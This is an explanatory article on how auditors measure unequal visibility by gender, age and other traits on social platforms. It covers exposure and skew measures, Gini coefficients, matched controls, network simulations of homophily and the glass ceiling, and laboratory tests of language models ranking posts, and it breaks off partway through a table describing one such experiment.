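# How auditors test whether social platforms give unequal visibility by gender, income, language and region

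## What unequal visibility means and how it is counted

Social platforms such as Facebook, TikTok, LinkedIn and X (Twitter until 2023) carry more posts than anyone could read, so software chooses which posts each user sees and in what order. Researchers, journalists and sometimes the companies themselves audit those choices, which means they run structured tests of the software's outputs to find out how it treats different people or content. Some audits examine whether women, people on low incomes, speakers of less common languages or residents of some regions reach fewer readers than other users do, or find it harder to take part at all.

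Visibility, or exposure, means how often and how prominently a person's posts appear to others. Auditors usually count it in impressions; an impression is one showing of one post on one screen. Participation is broader and includes having an account, posting, reaching readers and getting replies. A disparity is a measured difference in outcome between groups, whatever its cause. Two auditors can study the same platform in the same week and report disparities of very different sizes because they count different things or compare a group's results with a different share, called the baseline.

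### The stages of a feed

When a user opens the app, the platform first gathers a candidate pool, the posts it could show at that moment. Some come from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, an essay of 2023 by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, puts the pool at about a few hundred posts, which a fast and fairly crude filter picks out of everything on the platform. A slower model then estimates how likely this user is to like each candidate, reply to it, share it or watch it to the end, and the platform adds up the estimates:

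$$\text{score}(u,i)=\sum_a w_a\,P(a\mid u,i)$$

Here $P(a\mid u,i)$ is the predicted probability that user $u$ takes action $a$ on post $i$, and $w_a$ is the weight the company gives to that action. The feed is roughly the list of candidates in descending order of score. Further rules then separate consecutive posts by the same author, or insert unfamiliar posts to test whether the user likes them. Throughout this process, moderation filters delete posts that break the platform's rules or downrank them, which means showing them to fewer people without removing them.

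Current systems keep this outline. X published the code behind its main feed on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). In the documentation for the May update, X (2026) describes a mix of posts from followed accounts and posts that a retrieval model finds elsewhere, all ranked by a neural network built on the design of the language model Grok. The final score is still a weighted combination of predicted engagements, according to the copy of the documentation on the technology site HackerNoon. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, a commentary from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, questions whether partial publication brings clarity, since Grok's role in setting priorities stays unclear. More fundamentally, code describes the stages, but whose posts get through them depends on what the network has learned from users' behaviour, and an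 auditor has to measure that from the outputs.

A group can lose visibility at any stage. Its posts may enter fewer candidate pools because its members have fewer followers, score lower because past readers clicked on them less, or trigger a filter more often. Small losses can also grow as posts spread from reader to reader. In a simulation in the Knight First Amendment Institute's essay, cutting the chance that a user sees a post by 10% barely changed the post's reach, while a 20% cut reduced it tenfold. The simulation used a simplified network, but it shows why an auditor can't infer the size of a downranking penalty from the size of the loss in reach.

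### Three questions for an auditor

An auditor can examine what members of a group see as readers. The outcome might be the job posts, news or advertisements in their feeds, or how well the results serve them.

Auditors can also measure how widely a group's posts are seen. Here the group's members are authors rather than viewers, and the outcome is impressions, or replies and shares where the auditor has no impression counts. Most of the measures below are of this kind. Groups can be equal as viewers but very unequal as authors. For example, a platform could show men and women identical feeds that contain hardly any posts by women.

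Visibility also depends on whether a group's posts stay up. The natural measure is the share of its posts that moderators or filters remove, together with the share they remove wrongly. Removal distorts measurements of reach too, because an auditor who collects only the posts still online leaves the deleted ones out of the baseline. If a platform deletes a tenth of one group's posts and then ranks the rest fairly, that auditor will find nothing wrong.

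### Disparity, discrimination and proxies

Discrimination depends on why a disparity arose and whether anyone can justify it, so finding a disparity does not establish discrimination. Many legal systems distinguish treating people differently because of a trait (disparate treatment, in American usage) from applying a neutral-looking rule that burdens one group more (disparate impact). Similarly, a ranking system may use gender directly as an input, or it may lack that input and reach much the same result through proxies, which are measurable traits that stand in for gender.

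Proxies for gender, age and race are hard to keep out of a recommender, because it predicts how a user will respond to a post from how similar users responded to similar posts. These traits shape what people read and write, so a system that sorts people by behaviour also partly sorts them by trait. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay describes complaints from Black Netflix users that the film thumbnails they saw highlighted minor Black characters. Netflix replied that it does not ask for anyone's race, but sorting users by behaviour could still have produced the pattern they described.

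*LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026) separated the effects of post text, engagement figures and demographic details. Language models picked 10 posts out of 100 from authors whose ages were known from a survey. When the models received only the text, authors aged 65 and over were over-represented by 3.5 percentage points. The models favoured posts about news and social concerns, which made up 48.7% of what the oldest authors wrote and 15.3% of what the youngest wrote. Once the models also had engagement figures, adding the authors' actual demographic details changed little. A rule forbidding a platform to use an age or gender field would therefore have left most of this disparity in place.

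### Measures that compare groups

Suppose 1,000 people posted on a platform in one week, 400 of them women. Their posts drew 100,000 impressions, of which women's posts got 30,000. That is 75 impressions per woman and about 117 per man. The two simplest measures are the gap and the ratio of these means:

$$\bar I_W-\bar I_M = 75-116.7=-41.7 \qquad\qquad \frac{\bar I_W}{\bar I_M}=0.64$$

The gap is measured in impressions, so it grows when the whole platform gets busier. The ratio does not, so it is better for comparing platforms or months. A single viral post can distort both. If one woman's post had drawn another 20,000 impressions, the women's mean would have been 125 and the disparity would have changed direction, although the other 399 women would have been no better off. Audits that report only means, without medians or an uncertainty interval, therefore deserve suspicion.

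The other common approach starts from shares. Women got 30% of impressions, and skew is the difference between that share and their share of some baseline. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, use a logarithmic version for the first $k$ results of a ranked list:

$$\text{Skew}_g@k=\ln\frac{\text{group's share of the top }k}{\text{group's baseline share}}$$

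Because the skew is a logarithm, double the baseline share and half of it give values of equal size and opposite sign. In Geyik and colleagues' example from LinkedIn's search tool for recruiters, men are 40% of the qualified candidates and 20 of the top 100 results, so the skew for men is $\ln 0.5=-0.69$ (the paper prints −0.3, which is the base-10 value). The skew is undefined when a group is missing from the top $k$, since zero has no logarithm, and it can change a good deal with $k$. Geyik and colleagues therefore also report the lowest and highest skew across all groups, and an index that averages the divergence over lists of every length but doesn't show which groups are underrepresented.

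Everything now depends on the baseline. Say that women are half of the platform's users and wrote 33% of the week's posts:

| Baseline | Women's share of it | Share of impressions minus baseline | Log skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 50% | −20 points | −0.51 |
| Posters | 40% | −10 points | −0.29 |
| Posts | 33% | −3 points | −0.10 |

The impressions are the same in every row. A critic of the platform can report a shortfall of 20 points and its press office a shortfall of 3, and both have done the arithmetic correctly. It helps to break the disparity into a chain. Per user, women got 0.43 times as many impressions as men, and

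$$0.43 = 0.67 \times 0.74 \times 0.87$$

where 0.67 is the ratio of women's to men's rates of posting at all, 0.74 the ratio of posts per poster, and 0.87 the ratio of impressions per post. This week's ranking acts directly only on the 0.87. It would be a mistake to conclude that the platform has nothing to do with the rest, because people who get no response may well post less, or stop. A baseline of posts suits a test of the ranking rule, and a baseline of users suits a test of the platform as a place to take part. Even the user baseline leaves out everyone who is not online, and only a baseline of residents would count them.

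The narrowest baseline is the candidate pool, which outsiders rarely see. Pagan and colleagues built their own pools and compared the posts the models chose with the rejected ones. Comparing with rejected posts instead of the whole pool inflates the skew slightly. If women wrote 40 of 100 candidates and 3 of the 10 chosen, their share of the chosen posts is 10 percentage points below their share of the pool, but about 11 points below their share of the 90 rejected posts. Geyik and colleagues leave the baseline open and call it a "desired distribution". Someone has to choose it, since statistics cannot determine it, and it might come from a population, a legal mandate or a company's voluntary commitment.

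Impression counts already reflect a post's position, since a post far down the list often goes unseen. (Instagram reported that its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds in 2016.) Outside auditors usually have the ranked list without the counts, so they weight each position by the attention it is likely to get. If $P_{ij}$ is the probability that the system puts post $i$ in position $j$, and $v_j$ is the weight of that position, the post's exposure is

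$$E_i=\sum_j P_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad v_j=\frac{1}{\log_2(1+j)}$$

*The Ranking Effect* (2025) reports randomised experiments in which 585 participants saw the same posts at different ranks, and rank itself influenced how they engaged with them. According to *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), a survey of the field, researchers have no consensus on how to define exposure and disagree about how much position should count.

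The choice of weights changes the measured gap. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, imagine six job applicants: three men with relevance 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and three women with 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. (A relevance of 0.77 means that 77% of employers would find the applicant relevant.) The men's average relevance is 0.03 higher, and sorting by relevance puts all of them first. With the logarithmic weights, the men average 0.71 in exposure and the women 0.39, which is 45% less, although the paper puts it at 30%. Wang and Singhal (2026), in *Whose Posts Get Ranked*, a study of the social network Bluesky, prefer a weight of $1/j$, which falls faster down the list. Applied to the same ranking of applicants, it gives the women 66% less exposure than the men.

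### Measures that need no demographic labels

All of these comparisons require the auditor to know who belongs to which group. Platforms often don't hold that information, or won't use it for legal or privacy reasons, and guessing it from names or pictures brings errors of its own. Economists measure how unequal incomes are without asking who the rich are, and auditors have borrowed their tools. The best known is the Gini coefficient. For $K$ authors with impressions $V_1,\dots,V_K$,

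$$G=\frac{\sum_{p}\sum_{q}|V_p-V_q|}{2K\sum_i V_i}$$

The Gini coefficient is 0 when every author gets the same number of impressions and approaches 1 when one author gets them all. A simpler measure, the top share, is the percentage of all impressions that goes to the top 1% of authors. *Fairness through Experimentation* (2020) describes how LinkedIn built inequality measures into its A/B tests, in which a company gives two versions of a feature to random sets of users and compares the results. Outsiders can use these measures too. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) applies the Gini coefficient to what a set of monitoring accounts saw on X during that year's US election.

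The largest application, *Measuring Disparate Outcomes of Content Recommendation Algorithms with Distributional Inequality Metrics* (Lazovich, Belli and colleagues, 2022), came from inside Twitter. It covered more than 100 million authors who had tweeted in August 2021 and had at least one follower. It counted an impression when at least half of a tweet stayed on screen for at least half a second, and it also counted likes, retweets, replies, quotes and clicks on the author's profile. For every type of interaction, the Gini coefficient was above 0.95 and the top 1% of authors received more than 70% of the total. Profile clicks were the least concentrated and quote tweets the most. Ratios such as the top fifth's share divided by the bottom fifth's could be calculated only for impressions, because the bottom fifth received none of the other interactions.

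A figure of 0.95 is weaker evidence against the algorithm than it looks. The calculation adds up all the impressions an author received in the month without adjusting for how much the author wrote, and attention might have been very unequal under any ranking rule. An auditor can learn more about the algorithm by comparing sources of impressions. Tweets from accounts the reader followed spread impressions more evenly than tweets the system suggested from strangers. Among authors with few followers, impressions from suggestions were much more unequal, while among those with the most followers the difference almost disappeared. Lazovich and colleagues offer a structural explanation, which is that each new follower adds one reader for ordinary tweets, but suggested tweets can also reach all of that follower's followers. X has since changed its ranking system, so the figures describe the old one,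 but the method can be used on any platform that logs where its impressions come from.

These measures do not show which groups receive less visibility. Swapping the impressions of any two authors leaves the Gini coefficient unchanged, even if the swap moves a large number of impressions from women to men. *Reducing Population-level Inequality Can Improve Demographic Group Fairness* (Ghosh, Lazovich and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a toy example of six people. Holdings of 10, 20 and 30 units in one group and 40, 50 and 50 in the other reproduce the paper's figures, with a Gini coefficient of 0.25 and group means of 20 and 47. Exchanging the 10 for one of the 50s brings both group means to 33, but the coefficient is still 0.25. Transfers within each group lower the coefficient to 0.21 without changing the gap between the group means.

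Ghosh and colleagues tested whether concentration of engagement and gaps between groups move together, using 174,600 Twitter authors whom other researchers had matched to American voter records. For each day of 2021 they computed the concentration of likes and retweets and the differences between groups. Days with more concentrated engagement tended to have larger average differences by gender, race and age, with rank correlations of up to 0.61, and up to 0.78 for combinations of two traits. Political affiliation alone showed no significant relation. Some of the correlation may be mechanical, since one viral tweet raises both the Gini coefficient and the mean of its author's group. Their worst-case measure, one minus the ratio of the lowest group mean to the highest, does not rise merely because a day is busy, and it tracked concentration less closely. A falling Gini coefficient is therefore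 weak evidence that group gaps are falling too. Lazovich and colleagues themselves wrote that concentration measures can supplement comparisons between groups but never fully replace them.

### The dispute over controls

In the earlier example, posts by women got 0.87 times as many impressions as posts by men. That gap could arise because women wrote about different subjects, posted at different hours or had smaller followings. An auditor can test this by using matching or a regression to compare only posts that are alike in those respects. If the gap closes, the ranking rule treats similar posts similarly. But women may lose visibility because of their subjects and followings, in which case holding these constant removes the disparity the auditor is studying.

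The clearest demonstration comes from a study of readers, using a search engine instead of a feed. *Auditing Search Engines for Differential Satisfaction Across Demographics* (Mehrotra, Sharma and colleagues, 2017) examined two weeks of logs from Microsoft's Bing, covering 32 million views of results pages by 4 million American users. The team took ages and genders from account registrations and dropped anyone whose search history suggested a different age or gender. They gauged satisfaction from behaviour, such as whether the user rephrased the query or stayed more than 30 seconds on a result. In the raw numbers, older users appeared more satisfied on every measure, but older and younger people search for different things. Older users were looking for a particular website in 30% of their queries, which are easy to get right, compared with 13% for younger users, who made more rare queries.

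The team then matched searches across groups, keeping only queries aimed at a particular site that every group had made at least ten times, and only cases where the user ended on the same result and the first eight results on the page were the same. After matching, most of the age difference disappeared, but only 1.2 million of the 32 million page views and 19,000 of the 16 million distinct queries remained. Men and women showed no difference before or after matching.

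For the matched queries, this result suggests that Bing served the age groups about equally well. But the matching kept popular queries, which search engines generally answer well. If Bing served younger people badly, the problem would most likely be in the rare and difficult queries that the matching had excluded. A second method, a statistical model that adjusted for topic and difficulty but not for what the user wanted, could use all types of query. In this model, older users still scored somewhat better, and the difference widened as queries got harder. Mehrotra and colleagues concluded that older users seemed slightly more satisfied and left the cause open. They found the same pattern at a competitor, which made them suspect an unmodelled difference between the age groups, perhaps in reading speed, more than a fault in either engine. They also noted that the more an auditor controls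 for, the less widely the conclusion applies.

Studies of visibility face the same trade-off when they compare authors. When Pagan and colleagues adjusted for topic, length, tone and similar features, the demographic differences that had been significant shrank by a median of 32.8%, and 25 of 78 lost significance. Defenders of the models can cite this reduction, while critics can cite the 53 differences that remained significant. But explaining a difference by content does not show that the outcome is acceptable. The remaining differences also do not prove that the models detected anyone's identity, because the measured features capture only part of what distinguishes one text from another.

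Auditors can also match posts with identical text, which rules out wording as the cause of a difference in ranking. On Bluesky, where anyone can publish a ranked feed for others to use, Wang and Singhal found 64,853 cases in which different authors had posted the same words at nearly the same time and competed for the same feed. In 33% of them, one copy made the top 50 and another did not. Authors whose posts the feed had not shown before did worse, and when such a newcomer had more followers than the established rival, the newcomer's copy still ranked lower 74% of the time. The sample is mostly headlines, fan hashtags and greetings, and the study has no demographic data. Its results do show why auditors should be careful about controlling for an author's record on the platform. If earlier rankings kept a group out of view, its members now have thinner records and fewer followers, and adjusting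 for these hides the effect of the earlier rankings. Time of posting and language are safer controls because the ranking system did not produce them, though if a platform handles some languages badly, controlling for language would hide that disparity. An auditor who publishes both the raw and adjusted gaps, and names each control, lets readers see how much the result depends on the choice of controls.

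### Whether exposure should be equal

Once an auditor has chosen a measure and a baseline and found a gap, they need a standard to call it unfair. *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (2021), an overview of the technical literature, describes the main standards. Under equal exposure, groups $A$ and $B$ get the same average exposure, $E_A=E_B$. Under a merit standard, each group's exposure is proportional to its usefulness to readers, $E_A/U_A=E_B/U_B$. One variant replaces exposure with the impact of a ranking, such as the clicks that result. Another compares individuals instead of groups and requires exposure to be proportional to usefulness over a series of rankings, not within each one.

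The objection to equal exposure is that it ignores what readers want. Singh and Joachims note that demographic parity, the general form of the idea, reduces usefulness and can treat similar individuals differently, and that even a perfect predictor would usually fail to satisfy it. A platform could equalise impressions by showing people posts they do not want. Ghosh and colleagues counted likes and retweets instead of impressions partly so that such a change would not register as an improvement. More visibility can also harm someone who is facing harassment.

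Defenders of equal exposure reply that "usefulness" on a social platform mostly means predicted engagement, which the system learned from what people clicked when an earlier ranking decided what they saw. If readers undervalue posts by women, the system predicts less engagement for those posts, and the readers' prejudice is counted as a difference in merit. Singh and Joachims acknowledge in a footnote to their job-applicant example that the men's 0.03 advantage in relevance could come from bias among 3% of employers. Their example also shows that the two standards often reject the same ranking. The women's average relevance is 96% of the men's, so a merit standard would give them about 96% of the men's exposure, but sorting by relevance gives them 55%. The standards disagree only about the remaining 4%. On a feed where one group's predicted engagement is much lower, they disagree about far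 more, and it matters far more where the predictions came from.

An intermediate proposal, summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, would give up some ranking quality to spread views more evenly, on the grounds that an extra view is worth more to a producer with ten views than to one with ten million. The loss in quality depends on how close in quality the options are to begin with. When LinkedIn re-ranked recruiters' search results to match the gender mix of qualified candidates, nearly three times as many searches returned representative results, and Geyik and colleagues found no statistically significant change in the business measures. Recruiters choosing among many similar candidates may be an easy case. The trade-off is probably harder when a user opens an app to see what a particular friend has posted.

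## How simulations explain unequal visibility

The pattern of who follows whom can be enough to make a minority less visible on a platform, even if the platform doesn't store anyone's gender or ethnicity or pick up proxies for them from what people write. Researchers study this by simulating a population, specifying how its members choose whom to follow, adding a recommendation rule and tracking the outcome over many rounds. Because they set every rule, they can switch one off and see whether the disparity disappears, which outsiders can't do on a real platform.

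### Ninety people and a suggestion rule

Most of these models start with two groups of unequal size and add homophily and preferential attachment. Homophily is the tendency to connect with people who share one's attributes (Saxena, Kumar and Meena, *Homophily in Complex Networks*, 2025). Preferential attachment means that people who already have many followers gain new ones faster.

In a hypothetical network of 90 people, 72 belong to a majority and 18 to a minority, and each person follows nine others. If people ignored group membership, both groups would average nine followers per member. If everyone is instead twice as likely to follow a given person from their own group as a given person from the other, each majority member follows eight of their own and one minority member, while each minority member follows three of their own and six from the majority. Although both groups have the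 same preference, minority members then average 7 followers and majority members 9.5, because 72 people favor the majority and only 18 favor the minority.

Preferential attachment compounds this inequality. Suppose everyone follows nine more people in each round, with the same twofold preference, but now chooses in proportion to popularity. The minority, which is 20% of the population, got 15.6% of the original follows. It gets 12.1% of the new follows in the first round, 10.8% in the second and 10.0% in the third. Its share keeps falling, even though nobody's preference has changed, because each round starts from the inequality left by the previous one.

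Now suppose that users don't care about popularity at all, and that the platform adds a "people you may know" feature. It picks at random someone the user follows, then suggests someone whom that person follows. Users accept every suggestion from their own group and half of those from the other, until they have nine new follows. The rule has no data on groups. But many such two-step paths lead to a person with many followers, so the rule brings preferential attachment back in:

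| Round | Followers per minority member | Followers per majority member | Minority's share of new follows | Minority accounts in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 7.0 | 9.5 | 15.6% | 12 |
| 1 | 12.4 | 19.4 | 12.1% | 9 |
| 2 | 17.2 | 29.5 | 10.5% | 8 |
| 3 | 21.4 | 39.6 | 9.5% | 7 |

The last column scales the network up to 9,000 people, so a proportional top 100 would contain 20 minority accounts. The scaling assumes that each doubling of the follower threshold leaves a quarter as many accounts above it, a typical spread under preferential attachment. A group with half the followers per head then has only a quarter as many top accounts per head, so the gap among top accounts is wider than the gap in average followers. If people had kept finding each other by chance, with the same homophily, the figure would have stayed at 12.

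Ranking candidates by mutual connections, another common approach, would favour majority accounts even in the suggestions shown to minority users. In the starting network, an average majority account shares 0.92 mutual connections with a minority user, compared with 0.83 for an average minority account.

### The algorithmic glass ceiling

In *Homophily and the Glass Ceiling Effect in Social Networks* (2015), Avin, Mathieu and colleagues combined unequal groups, homophily and preferential attachment in a mathematical model. They proved that the minority's share shrinks among more popular accounts, which they called the glass ceiling effect. According to *Diagnosing Algorithmic Inequality in Social Networks* (2023), a tutorial by the computer scientist Ana-Andreea Stoica, each of the three conditions is necessary for the effect, and together they are sufficient.

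Stoica, Riederer and Chaintreau (2018), in *Algorithmic Glass Ceiling in Social Networks*, added a recommender. The Morning Paper's *Algorithmic glass ceiling in social networks* (2018) sets out their rules. A newcomer either picks someone at random or copies an existing person's link, which favours the popular. If the two belong to different groups, the link forms only with probability $\rho$; otherwise the newcomer tries again. In the second version of the model, some links come instead from a two-step walk like the one above. In both versions the number of accounts with $k$ connections falls off roughly as $k^{-\beta}$, so a larger $\beta$ means fewer accounts at the top. For any minority $R$ smaller than half, majority $B$, and any $\rho$ between 0 and 1, they proved that

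$$\beta_{\text{rec}}(R)>\beta(R)>3>\beta(B)>\beta_{\text{rec}}(B)$$

Recommendations reduce the number of top accounts that belong to the minority and increase the number that belong to the majority. The ninety-person example understates this effect because it gives both groups the same exponent, $\beta$. When the exponents differ, the minority's share approaches zero at the very top.

The team also used Instagram data. Columbia University's summary, Martineau's *How Social Networking Sites May Discriminate Against Women* (2018), describes a sample of 550,000 users from 2014, before the app suggested friends of friends as connections. Women were 54% of the sample but 48% of the accounts with at least ten likes or comments. The team then ran two standard suggestion rules on the data. Women held 36% of the accounts that would have been recommended to at least ten people under a rule based on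 common neighbours, and 30% under the two-step walk.

Published accounts disagree about women's share of the top 0.1% of users before any recommendations. Stoica's slides describe women's representation as worsening with popularity, but Martineau puts women at 54% of this group and NYU Journalism's *How algorithms pick winners and losers* puts them at 52%. Both articles report that women received only about a quarter of the recommendations in this group.

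This supports the theorem less than it appears to, because women were the majority in the sample and the theorem predicts that the majority has the advantage. The team attributes the discrepancy to unequal homophily. Men were 1.2 times as likely to engage with other men's photos as with women's, while the ratio for women was 1.1. Stoica's tutorial shows that a sufficiently lopsided preference can reverse the inequality and then the amplification too. The data also contain none of Instagram's own recommendations, so the results show only what two textbook rules would have done to a real network.

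### When the minority gains

The Instagram result raises the question of which group's homophily, or preference for its own members, affects the minority's visibility. In the ninety-person network, the minority gets 12.9% of follows if only the majority prefers its own members, but 22.7%, more than its share of the population, if only the minority does.

Espín-Noboa, Wagner and colleagues (2021), in *Inequality and Inequity in Network-based Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms*, explored these combinations systematically. In their model, person $i$ follows person $j$ with probability

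$$P(i\to j)=\frac{h_{ij}\,k_j}{\sum_l h_{il}\,k_l}$$

where $k_j$ is the number of followers $j$ already has and $h_{ij}$ is the pull between their groups. A value of 0.5 within a group is neutral, and below that people prefer the other group. The team generated networks of 2,000 people, with minorities of 10% to 50%, and ranked everyone with two algorithms. One was PageRank, which scores people highly when high scorers link to them, and the other was Twitter's old Who-to-Follow system. They called the Gini coefficient of the scores "inequality". "Inequity" was the minority's skew against its share of the network, averaged over every possible cutoff in the ranking.

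Preferential attachment alone produced a Gini coefficient of about 0.5 under PageRank but no group disparity. Adding homophily, the tendency to link to one's own group, produced disparities and raised the Gini coefficient to between 0.7 and 0.9. In a statistical model of the PageRank results, the majority's homophily accounted for 61% of the explanatory weight for inequity, the minority's for 31% and group size for 8%. The minority was under-represented when the majority was homophilic, matched its population share when both groups were neutral and was over-represented when the majority preferred outsiders. It could also avoid under-representation against a homophilic majority by being even more homophilic. Longer shortlists barely helped, as a minority under-represented in the top 5% often stayed so down to about the top 80%.

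From this, Espín-Noboa and colleagues suggested that minorities facing a homophilic majority could link more among themselves. Oliveira, Neuhäuser and Karimi (2024), in *Stronger together?*, found that this backfires for small groups. In their model, raising the minority's in-group tendency $h$ changes the gap $\Delta k$ between its average number of connections and the majority's by

$$\frac{\partial \Delta k}{\partial h}=2Nf-\frac{N}{2}-1$$

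where $N$ is the size of the network and $f$ the minority's share. In large networks this is negative whenever $f$ is below 25%. Among 1,000 people, raising $h$ by 0.1 costs a 20% minority about ten connections per head relative to the majority, and gains a 30% minority about ten.

The two models give different results because they differ in what happens when people make fewer links to outsiders. In Espín-Noboa and colleagues' model, people who link less outside their group link more inside it. Oliveira and colleagues let each pair connect with a fixed probability, so a small group has too few members to make up for the lost outside links. An auditor could check which model is more realistic by testing whether minority users who mostly follow their own group also follow fewer people overall.

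Suggestion rules don't always widen the gap either. In *Link recommendations*, Ferrara, Karimi and colleagues (2022) ran five rules for 30 rounds on networks of 1,000 people with a 30% minority, deleting an old link for every new one. Under three of the rules, including Who-to-Follow and a friends-of-friends rule, the median change in the minority's share of the top 10% was close to zero, though losses had a longer tail than gains. These three rules raised the majority's visibility when both groups had a homophily of 0.8, but could raise the minority's when its homophily was 0.9 and the majority's was 0.7. The minority lost most when both groups preferred outsiders, but it had often started out over-represented in those networks, so a falling share at the top doesn't by itself show that a group is under-represented.

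### From suggested people to suggested posts

In *Authenticity and exclusion*, Akpinar and Fazelpour (2024) simulated a feed used by 1,000 researchers, 20% of them from a minority. The probability that two users are linked is 0.5 if both are in the minority, 0.4 if both are in the majority and 0.1 if they are in different groups. Users post about their work, which interests both groups equally, and about two other subjects, each of which appeals mainly to one group. The ranking rule imitates RealGraph, a component of Twitter's published algorithm that predicted how likely two users were to interact. The rule uses shared connections, similar interests and past interactions.

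Past interactions create a feedback loop. People respond more to members of their own group on subjects outside work, and each response raises the ranking of everything else that author posts. The recommendation rule therefore ends up showing people more of their own group's research, although nobody in the simulation cares whose research they read. On average, the rule recommended minority members' professional posts 72% as often as those of the majority, and the disadvantage grew over time. When Akpinar and Fazelpour replaced the rule with random choice or simple topic matching, the disadvantage persisted but no longer grew.

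Most of the shortfall comes from the network. The settings imply that picking posts at random from followed accounts would already give minority researchers about 75% as many recommendations. The ranking rule had a much larger effect on who saw the posts, so an audit that counted only total impressions would have missed most of what it did. Majority members were 45% of minority researchers' followers but received 15% of the recommendations of those researchers' professional posts, compared with about 30% under random choice. On the subject that mainly interested the minority, its members wrote 49% of the posts but only 5% of those shown to majority users, compared with about 20% under random choice.

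In Akpinar and Fazelpour's simulation, minority researchers who shared the majority's other interests reached more majority readers, which the two read as an incentive to assimilate. This correlation was weak (0.14), and the negative correlation for interest in the minority's own subject was somewhat stronger (−0.23). The speed of the feedback loop also depends partly on how the model weights its signals. Akpinar and Fazelpour gave past interactions five times the weight of each of the other signals, in part so that effects would appear within 10,000 steps.

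In the newest simulation, visibility depended heavily on which posts the feed could choose from. Morini, Pansanella and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure*, simulated 1,000 agents who behaved identically and reacted to posts at random. When the feed ranked all recent posts by popularity, only 29% of creators were ever shown to anyone, and they had no more connections than the rest. Early luck decided who was seen, as a post's popularity at two hours old correlated at 0.98 with its later exposure. When the feed used the same ranking but drew up to 60% of its posts from followed accounts, nearly every creator reached someone. However, visibility shifted to the best-connected creators, whose reach was up to 40 percentage points higher than in a chronological version of that feed.

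Morini and colleagues had no groups in their model, so they did not test whether a minority would be disadvantaged. If a minority has fewer connections, as in the models above, a feed built around followed accounts would probably pass on that disadvantage, while a feed ranked by global popularity might not. As the network grew to 10,000 agents, their popularity feed built on followed accounts came to behave much like the global one, which is a reason to be cautious about conclusions from networks of 1,000.

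### What an auditor can take from a simulation

A simulation can prove that a mechanism is enough to produce unequal visibility. Because of Stoica and colleagues' theorem, a company can't argue that ignoring gender guarantees neutral suggestions. But a real disparity of the same size could have other causes, such as prejudiced readers or overactive moderation filters, and a simulation can't identify which cause is at work on a given platform. It also can't measure how large the effect is there, because the size of the simulated effect depends on numbers the researchers chose.

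Espín-Noboa and colleagues fitted their models to four real networks. The model combining homophily and preferential attachment best fit the links between political blogs and those between Wikipedia pages about politicians. Preferential attachment alone was a better fit for physics citations and a set of retweets. Ferrara and colleagues did not test their results on real data.

The models are more useful as a guide to what to measure. Auditors need to measure each group's homophily separately, since an average for the whole network would hide the asymmetry that determines who gains. Separate figures can still mislead. A natural measure, close to the one in *Exposure Inequality in People Recommender Systems* (2021), is the share of a group's links that stay inside the group minus the share expected from random linking. In the ninety-person network, this is 13 percentage points for the minority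 and 9 for the majority, although both have the same preference. An auditor relying on these figures would wrongly conclude that the minority was more closed.

Based on the models, auditors could also count impressions by both the author's group and the reader's, and repeat the count over time to see whether the gap widens, as it would under a feedback loop. To isolate the effect of "people you may know", they could compare the followers each group gained through suggestions with those it gained in other ways. This usually requires the platform's own logs, because follower counts don't show how each follower was gained.

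## Laboratory tests of language models that rank posts

Stoica and others ran simulations with ranking rules they wrote themselves. In a laboratory test, the auditor instead gives a commercial language model a batch of real posts, asks it to pick the best ones and checks who wrote them. The auditor needs no permission from a platform and controls all of the model's input. How well the results apply to a live feed depends on how closely the test resembles what platforms do, which has been changing quickly.

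### How far platforms have gone

A conventional recommender relies mainly on data about who clicked on a post. A language model can also assess the post's content, and it takes instructions in plain language, so a platform or a user can ask for informative or civil posts without building a new classifier for each quality.

*Polarization by Default* (Pagan, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) reports that X's owner, Elon Musk, announced in October 2025 that Grok would take over ranking and process more than 100 million posts a day. By November, Grok was also ranking posts in the feed of accounts that a user follows. The same paper describes Attie, a Bluesky tool in which Anthropic's model Claude builds a feed from the user's own description. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has told investors that the company is working on merging language models with the recommenders behind Facebook, Instagram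 and Threads, and LinkedIn has made a similar move.

On X, "ranking with Grok" covers two systems. The main ranker is based on Grok's design but does not follow written instructions. It uses a viewer's history of likes, replies and other actions to predict what that viewer will do with each candidate post. X says in its documentation that the ranker scores each post independently of the other candidates, and that the company has removed every hand-built feature. A separate service classifies posts, for example as spam or as breaking X's rules.

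X keeps changing how it ranks posts. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) notes that the weights X published in August 2026 reduced the value of a predicted reply from 13.5 to 5.0. In October, Musk said that X was developing models to better predict viewing time and completed reading, but IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) found no explanation of the rollout. In December, Mick, a practitioner who reads each code release, reported in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the feed software now looks up labels that Grok attaches to posts that fish for replies, but he could not confirm that the labels change any scores.

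Outsiders can't simply run X's system and see whom it favours. According to Pensler, in *Auf GitHub*, the August release added filters, more of the core ranking code, and a page where people who post regularly can download data on how the ranking treated them. But in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) worked backwards through the 2025 version from the finished feed and found 13 places where the running code depends on something X had not published. The missing parts included Grok's prompts and weights, so an auditor could see that Grok annotated posts, but not what determined the annotations.

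### Ninety versions of one task

Pagan and colleagues therefore tested models that anyone can pay to use. Their November 2026 experiment used 10,000 tweets by 1,000 people who had answered a YouGov survey. The respondents had stated their gender, age, race, ideology, party, education, marital status and religiosity, as well as their income, which few audits of social platforms have data on.

The team sorted the tweets by date and cut them into 100 batches of 100, so that competing posts came from about the same time. A model then picked ten posts from each batch. The team varied the model, the instruction and the information that came with each post:

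| What varied | Versions |
|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o Mini (OpenAI), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic), Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) |
| Instruction | Just "rank these posts" (neutral), or pick the posts that are most interesting to a general audience, popular, engaging, informative, or likely to provoke thought or debate ("controversial") |
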